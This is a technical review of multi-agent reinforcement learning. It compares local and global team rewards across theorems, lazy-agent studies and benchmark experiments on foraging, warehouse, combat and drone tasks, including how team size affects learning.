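They ran two demonstrations. In one, each agent's right action paid 1 with probability 0.8 and its wrong action with probability 0.2. One learner saw the local rewards. The other saw only the global reward and used least squares to work out how much each agent had contributed, which takes roughly as many trials as there are agents before the contributions are pinned down. The local learner needed far fewer samples. A policy gradient method trained on the global reward did much worse than both. (The text gives 400 agents, but the title of the matching graph says 200.)

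The other demonstration used a ring of computers that fail at random, more often when a neighbour has failed. Each agent decides when to reboot its machine, and the team earns reward for machines that are running. Agents trained by policy gradient on their own and their neighbours' rewards learned much faster than agents trained on the global reward. They needed about the same number of examples at every team size tested, up to more than 100 agents, while the number needed with the global reward grew roughly in proportion to team size. Because the local reward included the neighbours' rewards, it kept the cross terms most likely to matter.

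Rewards are frequent in both demonstrations. In the first, each agent earned a reward in half the trials just by guessing. The demonstrations are good evidence about credit assignment in large teams, but they don't show how local and global learners compare when almost no agent is rewarded.

### A sample-complexity theorem for the policy gradient

More recently, Le and Ta compared two policy gradients. The standard one weights each action by all of the team's later rewards. The other leaves out any reward a teammate receives before the action could have affected that teammate. Their method for working out which agents can affect which others is one way of combining local and global rewards.

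The theorem depends on how long an action takes to matter to others. Let T be the number of steps before agent j's action can influence agent i. The quantity Γ_j^i is the average of γ^T, taking whichever policy and starting step make it largest. It is 1 if the influence is immediate and 0 if it never happens. Γ_j is the sum of Γ_j^i over all agents i, and Γ is the sum of all the Γ_j, which lies between N and N². The number of samples that guarantees convergence is then at most proportional to

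- N³ × (largest Γ_j) for the standard gradient
- N × Γ × (largest Γ_j) for the gradient without irrelevant rewards

with the same remaining factors in both. These factors include 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is a trillion when γ = 0.99, so the bounds are useless as estimates of how many episodes to run. Their ratio, N²/Γ, is more informative.

If no agent ever affects another, Γ = N and dropping the irrelevant rewards reduces the training data needed by a factor of N. For four agents that is a factor of 4, close to the ratio of 395 to 98 in the sparse example. If every agent immediately affects every other, Γ = N² and there are no irrelevant rewards to drop.

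Most tasks fall in between, and those on small maps are close to the second case. Suppose some policy can bring any two of four robots into contact within 20 steps. With γ = 0.99, each Γ_j^i is then at least about 0.82 and Γ is at least 13.8, against an N² of 16. Dropping the irrelevant rewards therefore saves at most (16 − 13.8)/16 of the samples, or about 14%. The theorem uses the policy that brings agents together fastest, so the estimated saving is no larger when robots could meet but seldom do.

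Both bounds are upper limits on the data needed, so they don't prove that the standard gradient needs the larger amount. The proof also adds the squared sizes of several gradient terms as though the products between them were zero. Those products are generally positive when rewards are never negative, so the exact powers of N are less certain than the direction of the comparison.

Le and Ta's theorem covers two ways of maximising the *team* return. It doesn't cover agents that each maximise their own return, so it can't settle whether to train on r_i alone. It guarantees convergence only to a point where the gradient is small. Under an extra assumption, no single agent can do much better at that point by changing its own policy, but this is also true of two agents stuck working alone. In a very sparse task, the gradient is close to zero before training because the agents almost never earn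 a reward, so an untrained team can already meet the basic convergence condition.

### Lazy agents

A global reward can also lead one agent to stop contributing. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017), which introduced VDN, calls this the "lazy agent" problem. It first describes the problem in a fully centralised learner, a single program that sees both agents' observations and chooses both agents' actions. Once one agent learns something useful, the other is discouraged from learning because its exploration interferes with the first agent and lowers the team's reward.

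They illustrate this with a two-player football team rewarded for goals. One player becomes the better scorer. When the weaker player shoots, the team does worse on average than when the better scorer shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot.

This is hard to fix. Suppose, for example, that the stronger player scores on 50% of shots and the weaker one on 10%, and the weaker player currently shoots or passes with equal probability. Shooting instead of passing lowers the team's expected score by 0.4 goals. Under the global reward, the gradient on shooting is 1/4 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.1, so the weaker player learns to shoot less. More data would only make this estimate more precise, because the team currently does better when the weaker player passes. As that player shoots less, the team never finds out whether practice could have raised its scoring rate to 60%.

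If the weaker player received a local reward for its own goals, its gradient would be 1/4 × 0.1 = +0.025. It would keep shooting and get practice, but until it improved, each shot would lose the team 0.4 goals on average. This misaligned reward could eventually lead to a better team, or just as easily to a player who never passes.

Noise can also make agents lazy. Sunehag and colleagues note that an independent learner with a shared reward receives "spurious" rewards caused by teammates it can't see. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) uses "lazy" for agents that fail to contribute because they may not understand whether they caused the reward. Its method estimates whether an agent's observations are causally related to the team reward and penalises the agents whose observations are not. Pina and colleagues report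 that this improved independent learners, both as a team and individually.

This kind of laziness is also self-reinforcing. If three of the four separate learners now always choose the right action while the fourth has drifted to choosing it one time in ten, the fourth needs about 500 episodes with local rewards for its signal to match its noise, and about 2,130 with the global reward. Its own successes have become rare, while its teammates' successes, which carry no information about its own actions, have become twice as common.

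Value decomposition doesn't always prevent lazy agents. Sunehag and colleagues tested their methods on Fetch, a grid task in which two agents carry items from a pickup point to a drop point, and the team earns 3 points for each pickup and 5 for each return. On the map with a single narrow corridor between the two ends, a VDN team with separate networks still developed a lazy agent. A team with one shared network and a role label for each agent learned the task perfectly. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found laziness in teams of language models, with one agent dominating while the other contributed little.

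In *Lazy Agents*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2023) found that in sparse-reward tasks, lazy agents harm both exploration and the use of what the team has already learned. They define a fully lazy agent by the causal effect of its actions on *external states*, the parts of the environment outside the agents. To measure that effect, their method learns a model of how the external states change and uses it to estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

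Agents then earn two extra rewards, one for their individual effect on the external states and one for their effect as a group. The method achieved state-of-the-art results on sparse-reward versions of the StarCraft challenge and on Google Research Football, a simulated football game. Agents can earn these rewards before the team scores, so the rewards help with exploration as well as credit assignment. But agents can also earn them without making progress on the task. A warehouse robot, for example, could do so by carrying shelves that nobody requested. A designer would therefore have to apply the same alignment check to these rewards as to any other local reward.

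## Running and reading a direct comparison

The theory predicts that local rewards reduce the amount of training data needed and that misaligned ones lead agents to work against the team. It can't predict how large either effect will be in a particular task, so a designer who has the resources should train the team separately with each type of reward. The comparison is informative only if the reward is the only thing that changes.

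### How to run the test

Check the local reward for alignment first. Then:

1. Use the same algorithm for both rewards, so that IPPO on local rewards competes with IPPO on the global reward. If the algorithm has a centralised critic, the critic should predict each agent's own return in the local runs and the team's return in the global runs.
2. Judge both by team return, measured in separate test episodes with the environment's own rewards. In LBF, a score above 1 is a sign that the code has counted the same food more than once.
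3. Tune the settings separately for each reward, with the same number of trial runs.
4. Keep the rewards on the same scale.
5. Give both the same number of environment steps, and plot the whole learning curve.
6. Repeat every run with enough random seeds (starting numbers that fix a run's random choices) to show how often each team fails completely.
7. Do all of this with a policy gradient learner and again with a value-based one. QMIX can't take local rewards, so IQL is the natural value-based choice.
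8. Report each task separately as well as any average.

With N agents, a summed global reward is N times the mean, and this difference in scale affects exploration. If three agents collect food worth 1/2 in total, each receives 1/2 under the sum and 1/6 under the mean. Local rewards also average 1/6 per agent, so the summed reward is three times as large. Actor-critic methods usually add a small bonus for keeping the policy random, with a fixed weight such as 0.001. Tripling the rewards shifts the balance between reward and bonus as much as cutting that weight to a third, so the team with the summed reward explores less. The experimenter can avoid this by using the mean or by standardising the rewards, which means subtracting their recent average and dividing by their recent spread.

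Settings that suit one reward may not suit the other. A noisier reward, for example, may need a lower learning rate. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each algorithm with a grid search, training every combination of settings with three seeds and keeping the best. A small grid with three learning rates, two weights for the randomness bonus, and rewards standardised or not has 12 combinations, which takes 36 runs per reward with three seeds each. The final runs need new seeds because the winning settings scored well partly by luck.

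The number of training steps can decide the result. If N agents mostly work separately, learning from a global reward takes roughly N times as much data as learning from local rewards. Suppose three agents solve a task in 4 million steps with local rewards and in 12 million with the global reward. The global reward would appear to fail in an experiment that stopped at 5 million steps, but would match local rewards in one that ran for 20 million. Learning curves from the longer run would show both the slower learning and the equal final performance.

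Seeds matter more in sparse-reward tasks because a run often either solves the task or learns nothing. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran eleven algorithms with five seeds each. On one LBF task, QPLEX, a more flexible relative of QMIX, scored 0.60 ± 0.49. Three runs scoring 1 and two scoring 0 would give that mean and standard deviation.

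Five runs of each can't distinguish two such methods unless their success rates are very far apart. If one reward succeeds in all five runs and the other in two, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.17, well above the usual 5% threshold. Five successes against one only just meets it. Reliably distinguishing a 90% success rate from a 50% one takes about 20 runs of each.

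### Level-Based Foraging with two reward rules

Le and Ta come closest to this procedure on sparse tasks. They trained IPPO and MAPPO separately on local and global rewards in six LBF tasks. They ran IQL only on local rewards, and QMIX and QPLEX only on the global reward, so only the IPPO and MAPPO runs isolate the effect of the reward.

All the IPPO and MAPPO runs used the same settings, which closely followed those Papoudakis and colleagues had tuned on global rewards. If the settings favoured either reward, it was probably the global one. The global reward was the sum of the local ones, without standardisation, so the two were also on different scales, which could have helped or hurt either one.

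Local rewards consistently beat the global reward on the three tasks that used the standard reward rule (10x10-3p-3f, 15x15-3p-4f and 15x15-4p-3f). On 15x15-3p-4f, MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX all struggled with the global reward, which Le and Ta attribute to the sparsity of the rewards. On 15x15-4p-3f, which has an extra agent, MAPPO reached an optimal policy with the global reward, but more slowly and with more variation than with local rewards.

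IQL on local rewards also beat QMIX on the global reward on both of the larger grids. On the 10 by 10 grid, both methods solved the task, but IQL was slightly slower.

The other three tasks were 8x8-2p-4f-coop, 10x10-2p-3f-coop and 15x15-3p-4f-coop. They used the winner-takes-all rule, and every food needed at least two agents. With local rewards, MAPPO, IPPO and IQL all failed on both two-agent tasks but did better on the three-agent task.

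The two-agent failures fit the earlier example, in which the weaker agent had no reason to help because its partner received the whole reward. Here the stronger agent can't load anything alone, so the team earns nothing.

Le and Ta list QMIX among the methods that failed on the two-agent tasks, although their set-up gives QMIX the global reward. If QMIX did fail with the global reward, joint loading was hard for some learners however the reward was divided. Unlike the standard tasks, the two-agent tasks require joint loading, and they also change which agents are rewarded. Running them with the standard reward split would have separated the two effects, but Le and Ta didn't do this.

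Christianos and colleagues ran something close to the missing experiment. On 8x8-2p-2f-coop, which uses the standard reward split, independent actor-critic agents with local rewards scored 0.37. Agents with local rewards can therefore learn some joint loading when both are rewarded for it. This suggests that the winner-takes-all rule caused much of the failure in Le and Ta's tasks. QMIX scored 0.79 with the summed reward, but its standard deviation was 0.31, and this comparison changes the algorithm as well as the reward.

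### How the average hides the split

Over all six tasks, Le and Ta report these scores:

| Algorithm | Local rewards | Global reward |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 |

On the three standard tasks, the choice of reward affects IPPO, and MAPPO does not do better with the global reward. Someone who read only this table would conclude the opposite on both points.

The scores are interquartile means. The experimenter pools the runs from all the tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The made-up scores below show how this affects the result when a method is excellent on some tasks and useless on others.

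| Made-up task | Local rewards | Global reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard B | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Standard C | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Winner takes all A | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Winner takes all B | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Winner takes all C | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.67 | 0.68 |

These made-up interquartile means are almost the same as the ones for IPPO. Yet local rewards score 1.0 against 0.6 for global rewards on the standard tasks, and 0.17 against 0.67 on the others. The interquartile mean also leaves out most of the failures, because a third of the local runs scored 0 and the calculation discards three quarters of those.

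The average also depends on which tasks the experimenter picks. Five standard tasks and one winner-takes-all task would have put local rewards well ahead, and the opposite mix would have put them far behind. Le and Ta designed the winner-takes-all tasks to make cooperation hard to learn from local rewards, so the even split in their experiment isn't evidence of how common such rewards are in practice. A designer can learn more from the tasks whose reward rule is most like their own.

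### Combat and navigation tasks

In SMAClite, MAPPO did better with the global reward in the battle with 25 marines, and better with local rewards on the corridor map, where the team has only 6 units. Le and Ta ran six battles, and QMIX with the global reward did well in all of them. QPLEX performed much like QMIX, except that it learned more slowly in one battle and learned nothing in another.

Based on the noise argument, MAPPO should show the opposite pattern, because a global reward should be noisiest with 25 agents. The incentive to steal kills may have outweighed the noise in that battle, though the experiment didn't test this.

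Tuning is another possible explanation. Le and Ta ran QMIX and QPLEX with settings that other researchers had fine-tuned for the original StarCraft benchmark. They ran MAPPO with older default settings, which they blame for its unstable learning in all versions. On the original StarCraft version of corridor, Papoudakis and colleagues trained with a global reward for 40 million steps, and MAPPO won 68% of its battles and IPPO 82%, with wide variation between runs. A global reward can therefore work on that map, or at least on a close variant of it, when the settings are good and the training is long.

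SMAClite rewards agents for damage throughout a battle, so we can learn little about sparse tasks from its results. The same is true of a navigation task that Le and Ta built to study noise, in which agents move towards landmarks and receive a reward at every step. Le and Ta added random noise with variance 1 to each agent's reward, so the sum of N agents' rewards contains noise with variance N. The global reward did well with few agents and got worse as the team grew, while local rewards scaled better. This confirms the variance argument in a case where they added the noise deliberately.

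### Individual and shared rewards for drones

*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li and Li, 2026) compares local and global rewards on simulated drones that carry out jobs such as inspecting wind turbines. Each drone learns independently with its own deep Q-network, a value-based method in which a neural network learns the value of each action.

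In each mission, K drones leave a base to work on K tasks placed at points on a grid. Each task takes one to five steps of work. Several drones can work on the same task, and one drone can do several tasks. The mission succeeds if the team finishes every task and every drone has enough battery left to fly home. Li and Li measured the success rate and the number of steps, with a limit of 600 steps per mission.

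With individual rewards, a drone earns 1 for each step of work it completes. When the tasks are done, it also receives a bonus for the battery it has left, or a penalty if any drone can't get home, so its reward depends partly on its teammates. With the shared reward, all drones receive the same number at every step.

In one experiment, Li and Li made the grid larger:

| Grid | Drones (and tasks) | Share of points with a task |
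|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 10 | 40% |
| 6 by 6 | 15 | 42% |
| 7 by 7 | 20 | 41% |
| 8 by 8 | 26 | 41% |

With individual rewards, the success rate stayed close to 100% on every grid, and missions took only slightly longer on the larger ones. With the shared reward, the success rate fell sharply as the grid grew, and missions came to take close to the full 600 steps.

Li and Li present this as an effect of grid size, but the number of drones also rose from 10 to 26. Reward sparsity hardly changed across the grids. Only one of a drone's ten actions is to work on a task, so if it is over a task about 40% of the time and picks actions at random, it earns a reward about once in 25 steps. An untrained robot in the small RWARE warehouse takes around 100,000 steps to earn a local reward, so the drone experiment is better evidence about team size than about sparse rewards.

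The other experiment kept the 5 by 5 grid and used 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 tasks, again with as many drones as tasks. The two rewards had similar success rates at every density, and both rates rose towards 100% as the number of tasks grew. Drones with individual rewards needed fewer steps at all five densities. Their advantage was clearest with 6 and 8 tasks and smaller with 10.

Li and Li explain the smaller gap at 10 tasks by saying that rewards are easier to find when there are many tasks, so poor credit assignment does less harm. That is plausible, but the runs with more tasks also had more drones, which makes credit assignment harder. A cleaner test would keep four drones and vary only the number of tasks, which the simulator allows.

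The tuning favoured individual rewards. Li and Li chose the batch size, exploration rate and update schedule on the individual-reward model with four drones, then kept them for the comparison. They refer readers to an earlier paper for the shared reward's formula. If that formula adds up the progress of all the drones, the reward grew with the team, and settings chosen for small individual rewards would have suited it less with each increase in size. The experiment can't show how much of the collapse retuning for the shared reward would have prevented.

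### Global rewards that worked

In other experiments, agents were able to learn sparse tasks from a global reward. Papoudakis and colleagues trained nine algorithms on a global reward. The table gives the scores of seven of them on two large LBF grids, where the maximum score is 1, and in the tiny RWARE warehouse with four robots, where the score is the number of deliveries.

| Algorithm | 15x15-3p-5f | 15x15-4p-3f | RWARE tiny, 4 robots |
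|---|---|---|---|
| IA2C | 0.89 | 0.99 | 26.3 |
| MAA2C | 0.87 | 1.00 | 32.5 |
| IPPO | 0.77 | 0.98 | 31.8 |
| MAPPO | 0.77 | 0.96 | 49.4 |
| IQL | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| VDN | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.8 |
| QMIX | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

The four actor-critic methods learned all three tasks. The value-based methods (IQL, VDN and QMIX) learned almost nothing in the warehouse and little on 15x15-3p-5f, although they received the same reward.

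Christianos and colleagues found the same divide. QMIX scored 0 in both of the RWARE tasks where they tested it. QMIX requires a shared reward, so to check whether that was the cause, they trained independent actor-critic agents on a shared reward in the easiest RWARE task, and the agents learned it. They don't report a score for this run, and one easy task can't show whether the shared reward slowed learning, but the run does show that agents can learn a very sparse task from a shared reward.

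### Why the results disagree

Every global-reward method struggled on 15x15-3p-4f in Le and Ta's experiments, while four of them scored between 0.77 and 0.89 on 15x15-3p-5f in the benchmark. But in both studies, MAPPO learned well from the global reward on 15x15-4p-3f and QMIX failed. The apparent conflict to explain is therefore limited to the actor-critic methods' results on the three-agent tasks.

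The benchmark's task has five foods instead of four, so random agents are beside food about 25% more often. This makes the task easier to start learning, but the difference seems too small to turn a clear failure into 0.89.

Tuning probably contributed more. The benchmark used 15x15-3p-5f to choose the settings for all its LBF tasks, so the 0.89 is close to a best case. Each score is also the highest average from 41 evaluations during training, which overstates how well unstable methods perform. Le and Ta used a higher learning rate for IPPO and MAPPO (0.0005 instead of 0.0003) and estimated the value of actions differently. Tuning on the test task can't be the full explanation, though, because the same settings gave 0.96 or more on 15x15-4p-3f.

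Training length may matter most. The benchmark gave actor-critic methods 20 million steps in LBF. By the N-fold estimate, a task that three agents learn in 5 million steps with local rewards would take about 15 million with a global reward. The agents would learn it within the benchmark's 20 million steps, but a run of 10 million would look like failure. The theory and both sets of results are consistent with a global reward slowing actor-critic learners without stopping them from learning.

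Training length also affects comparisons between algorithms. The benchmark trained IQL, VDN and QMIX for only 2 million steps in LBF, a tenth as many as algorithms that don't reuse old experience, because reusing it reduces the need for new steps. The three algorithms' share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% within the first 50,000 or 200,000 steps. If that early random play produced too few rewards to learn from, they spent most of the run repeating behavior that earned nothing. The gap between 0.89 and 0.09 therefore can't safely be attributed to the algorithms alone.

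Episode length also helps explain a large gap between two papers' scores. Christianos and colleagues trained independent actor-critic agents on *local* rewards on 15x15-3p-4f, and the agents scored only 0.13. IA2C, which is much the same algorithm, scored 0.89 with a *global* reward on the benchmark's similar task. Christianos and colleagues used 25-step episodes, while the benchmark's software uses 50 steps in its example. The networks, settings and amount of food also differed. Conditions were closest within the experiment that produced the 0.13, where QMIX with the summed reward scored 0.03, so local rewards were still ahead.

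A similar comparison for the warehouse is more informative because both studies used 500-step episodes and four robots:

| Warehouse | Independent actor-critic, local rewards | IA2C, global reward | MAPPO, global reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 40.1 | 26.3 | 49.4 |
| Small | 13.8 | 6.5 | 27.0 |

The local column comes from Christianos and colleagues and the global columns from the benchmark. With nearly the same algorithm, agents trained on local rewards made about 1.5 times as many deliveries as agents trained on a global reward in the tiny warehouse, and 2.1 times as many in the small one, where rewards are rarer. Local rewards were expected to do better, based on the theory. But the two studies built their networks differently, and the maps may differ by a row of cells, so the ratios are only rough estimates of the reward's effect. MAPPO with a global reward beat the simpler method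 with local rewards on both maps, so changing the algorithm made more difference than changing the reward.

For value-based learners, the reward itself seems to matter a great deal. In Le and Ta's experiments, IQL with local rewards beat QMIX with the global reward on the large standard grids. That comparison changes both the algorithm and the reward, but the benchmark's scores with the global reward help to separate their effects. On 15x15-3p-5f, IQL scored 0.17 and QMIX 0.09, so the algorithm alone makes little difference on this type of task, and most of IQL's lead with local rewards probably comes from the reward. The inference is weaker on 15x15-4p-3f, where IQL scored 0.54 and QMIX 0.15.

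One experiment would settle most of this. It would train IPPO and IQL on 15x15-3p-4f with both rewards, tune each combination separately, and run each for at least 20 million steps with about 20 seeds. These 80 final runs are feasible because simulating an LBF step takes about a fifth of a millisecond on a laptop. Training the networks takes additional compute, but the benchmark's LBF experiments ran on single processor cores.

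### Global rewards since the 2021 benchmark

Papadopoulos and colleagues later trained eleven algorithms on a shared global reward, all for the same number of steps, 10 million in LBF and 40 million in RWARE. QMIX therefore had as much experience as MAPPO, unlike in the earlier benchmark. The LBF tasks in this later study are all of the "coop" kind.

| LBF task (all "coop") | MAA2C | MAPPO | QMIX | QPLEX |
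|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8x8, 3 agents, 2 foods | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 12x12, 2 agents, 2 foods | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 11x11, 3 agents, 2 foods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 20x20, 5 agents, 3 foods | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 25x25, 8 agents, 5 foods | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 30x30, 7 agents, 4 foods | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

MAA2C nearly solved a "coop" task with three agents, which no algorithm in the earlier benchmark had managed. It also collected more than half the food on average on the three largest grids. QMIX did well on two of the smaller grids but failed on the large ones, even with five times as many training steps as in the earlier benchmark. Too little training therefore doesn't fully explain QMIX's poor results in that benchmark.

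Grid size alone doesn't reliably predict whether a global reward will work. Almost every method failed on the 11 by 11 task, but this didn't happen on much larger grids with more agents. The tasks also differ in how far the agents can see, which is four cells in the 11 by 11 task and seven or eight on the large grids.

Papadopoulos and colleagues used RWARE's hard setting. QMIX delivered essentially nothing, but QPLEX averaged 11.7 deliveries with four robots in the tiny warehouse, with a spread of 10.8. On the same task, MAPPO averaged 17.1 and the best methods averaged about 27 or 28. One of the best was CDS, which builds on QPLEX and encourages agents to behave differently from each other while sharing useful experience. Papadopoulos and colleagues use results like QPLEX's to dispute the earlier benchmark's conclusion that value decomposition needs fairly dense rewards.

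In the small warehouse, HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO that updates the agents one after another, had the highest average, 9.7. MAPPO averaged 4.1, compared with 27.0 in the earlier benchmark, which had twice as many requests. Much of that drop is probably due to the rarer reward, since both studies trained MAPPO for 40 million steps.

Papadopoulos and colleagues kept the default or originally published settings and did no extensive tuning, so some of the failures may be avoidable. They also did not train any agents on local rewards. Their results suggest that a shared reward may be enough for a similar task with a good actor-critic method, but they do not measure how much faster or better the same team would have learned from local rewards.

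## Adding agents to a sparse task

Le and Ta suggest that an extra agent made one of their sparse foraging tasks easier. This can happen because a larger team searches more of the map at each step and each agent has more possible partners for food that takes two agents to collect. But an extra agent also adds noise to a global reward, crowds the map and takes rewards that a teammate would have earned. A simple probability calculation shows when an extra agent is likely to help overall.

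### What a fourth agent changes

If each untrained agent earns a reward in 2% of episodes, independently of its teammates, a team of N agents earns at least one reward in an episode with probability 1 − 0.98^N.

| Team size | Team earns a reward | Chance that a given agent earned one, if the team did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9% | 34% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 26% |

With a fourth agent, the team receives a reward about a third more often. But each agent still earns a reward in only 2% of episodes, so from its point of view, all the extra rewards were earned by its teammates.

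For agents that learn separately, these extra rewards are just noise. Repeating the earlier signal-and-noise calculation with these numbers, an agent on a global reward needs 146 episodes in a team of three and 195 in a team of four before its signal matches its noise. With local rewards it needs 48 in either team. As a rule of thumb, the cost is about N/q episodes with a global reward and 1/q with local rewards, where q is the share of episodes in which one agent earns something. An extra agent therefore helps separate learners only if it raises q. (Agents that share a network can also learn from each other's rewards.)

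Joint food is one case where q rises. Three agents form three pairs, and four agents form six. On the 15 by 15 grid with four foods, a given pair of random agents loads an item together about once in 38,000 steps, so a team of three gets a joint load about once in 12,700 steps and a team of four about once in 6,300. With four agents, each agent has three possible partners instead of two, so it takes part in joint loads 50% more often, which is a gain with either local or global rewards.

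If every agent has to help load each item, an extra agent makes rewards much rarer. By the same rough count, three agents acting at random on that grid all load the same item on about 1 step in 25 million, about 670 times less often than two agents do. That helps explain why no algorithm in the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues learned such a task with three or more agents in at most 20 million training steps.

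The same count fits results from Papadopoulos and colleagues, who trained agents for 10 million steps. In their task with three agents and two foods on an 8 by 8 grid, random play should produce a joint load about once every 1.1 million steps, and MAA2C scored 0.98. On an 11 by 11 grid, random play should produce one about every 7.8 million steps, and MAA2C scored 0.00. The agents' field of view may also have mattered.

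MAA2C did better on the much larger grids with five to eight agents. An item has only four neighbouring cells, so those tasks can't have required the whole team to load an item, even though their names include "coop". Papoudakis and colleagues recommend the "coop" setting only for teams of up to four. In the larger teams, at least one agent is spare for any item, so extra agents do add possible partners.

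An extra agent also takes rewards from the others. Rewards in a solved LBF episode sum to 1, so an agent's average local return in a solved episode drops from 1/3 to 1/4 when a fourth joins. This hardly matters while agents still act randomly and seldom collect anything, but it matters later, when a teammate often reaches the food first.

### Rewards for enabling a teammate

Teammates can also make rewards easier to learn from when one agent's work lets another earn something. An enabling action earns nothing itself but allows a reward to be collected elsewhere. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) study such actions in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*.

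The basic example has two places, a signal place and a reward place. At each step, an agent stays where it is or moves to the other place. Visiting the signal place switches on a signal but earns no reward. An agent in the reward place earns r if the signal is on and 0 if it is off. Collecting the reward switches the signal off, so an agent has to visit the signal place again before any agent can earn another reward.

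A single agent should alternate between the two places, but it gets no reward at the signal place and has to learn that its visit there made the next reward possible. If n agents share their rewards equally, each receives the team's mean reward, so an agent at the signal place immediately receives at least r/n when a teammate is collecting.

Radke and colleagues prove that this happens more often in larger teams. Let ζ be the probability that a given teammate is *not* in the reward place. If the teammates move independently, at least one of them is there with probability

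1 − ζ^(n−1)

which rises towards 1 as the team grows. If agents are equally likely to be in either place, it is 1/2 for a team of two and 7/8 for a team of four. The proof assumes that agents start with random policies that eventually explore everything, that rewards arrive during the episode and any agent can collect them, and that an enabling action earns a lone agent the lowest possible reward.

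The theorem covers how often an enabling agent receives a reward. To learn to enable, though, an agent must receive *more* for enabling than for doing something useless. Suppose an agent chooses between the signal place and a third place where nothing happens. Each teammate is equally likely to be in the signal place or the reward place, and the signal lasts for one step. The agent's average reward, in units of r, is then:

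| Team size | Some teammate is in the reward place | Agent at the signal place | Agent doing nothing useful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.094 |
| 8 | 99.2% | 0.438 | 0.431 | 0.007 |

The reward for enabling rises with team size, as the theorem predicts, but the reward for doing nothing rises faster because in a large team another agent has probably already switched on the signal. With eight agents, an agent would have to detect a difference of 0.007r between the two rewards. In this example, adding one teammate helps a lot, but each further teammate makes the enabling action harder to learn.

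The example is a good model of tasks with a division of labour, such as the Forced Coordination kitchen, where the supplier earned nothing for passing onions unless it shared the cook's bonus. The example fits poorly with RWARE, where each robot can fetch and deliver a shelf by itself, and with LBF, where agents who help with a load receive a share of the reward anyway. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect an extra agent to help in either environment.

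### How much a team reward tells each agent

Radke and colleagues also have a theorem that has the opposite implication. They measure the information in an action by how much knowing the action changes the predicted distribution of the return. If every action leads to the same distribution, the information is zero and the agent has nothing to learn from. They call a task *information-sparse* if this information is below a small threshold on average, or if it hardly varies from one action to another.

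They argue that the mean reward of n agents approaches a constant as n grows, so its variance shrinks to zero. They conclude that the information in the team's actions also shrinks to zero, and that a large enough team will make a learnable task information-sparse.

The proof doesn't support this conclusion. It assumes that the mean reward is a normal variable and that its entropy (its uncertainty) reaches zero when its variance does, but the entropy of a normal variable falls to minus infinity as its variance approaches zero. When each agent's reward is 0 or 1, the entropy of the team's mean reward grows with the number of agents. Dividing the summed reward by the number of agents makes it smaller without removing any information, and a learner that standardises its rewards undoes the division.

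As agents are added, the team reward provides less information about any one agent. Suppose each agent's own reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The table gives the total uncertainty in the team reward, in bits, and how many bits of information it provides about one agent's own reward.

| Team size | Entropy of the team reward | Information about one agent's reward |
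|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 0.22 |

For larger teams, the values in the last column fall roughly in proportion to 1/n, which fits the earlier estimate that learning from a global reward takes about n times as much data. So the practical conclusion still holds, but for a different reason than the one in the proof.

Radke and colleagues infer from their two theorems that there is a best team size, large enough to reward enabling actions and small enough for agents to recognise their own contributions. They leave measuring the thresholds that determine this size, which vary by task, to future work, so a designer still has to find it by trying several sizes.

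### Experiments on team size

Radke and colleagues tested these ideas in four environments, using agents that learned individually from the team's mean reward.

*4-States* adds two useless places to the signal-and-reward example. Agents learn a table of action values, choose actions at random 30% of the time, and end up somewhere unintended on 10% of their moves. A single agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 66.5%. The best possible reward per agent is half a unit per step for both, so the pair did do better. But the pair had an easier job, because one agent can stay at the signal place and the other at the reward place, while a single agent has to keep moving between them.

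Adding more agents to 4-States brought diminishing gains and then made learning worse. Large teams went to the signal place too often and the reward place too rarely, and their learned values for different actions were nearly equal. This is what we would expect from the last column of the signal-place example.

*Cleanup* is a grid world in which agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, which earns nothing. Teams of two and four did best. Radke and colleagues mapped a run with a team of four, in which two agents cleaned different parts of the river and two picked apples. With six, three agents cleaned and three picked, but two of the cleaners covered the same stretch and the extra cleaning produced few additional apples.

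In *Neural MMO*, a large foraging world, agents need both food and water and are rewarded for any increase in whichever they have less of. A single agent never learned to collect both and received no reward. Teams of two to four did best, with some agents collecting food and others water. In teams of five or nine, agents got in each other's way, even though the map was large enough for them to avoid this, and two of the nine drifted back to the empty centre late in the episode.

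Neural MMO is the closest of the four to a sparse task, because a lone agent found no reward. But the teammates also pooled their food and water, so an agent in a team needed to learn only half the job. The experiment can't separate the benefit of sharing rewards from that of sharing supplies.

These three experiments provide limited evidence about local and global rewards for two reasons. First, they compare teams with a single agent working alone, and none trained several agents on their own local rewards, so the results mix the effect of adding agents with the effect of sharing a reward. Second, the scores in Cleanup and Neural MMO are means per agent, and a lower mean doesn't imply a lower team return. For example, six agents who average 80 apples collect more in total than four who average 100.

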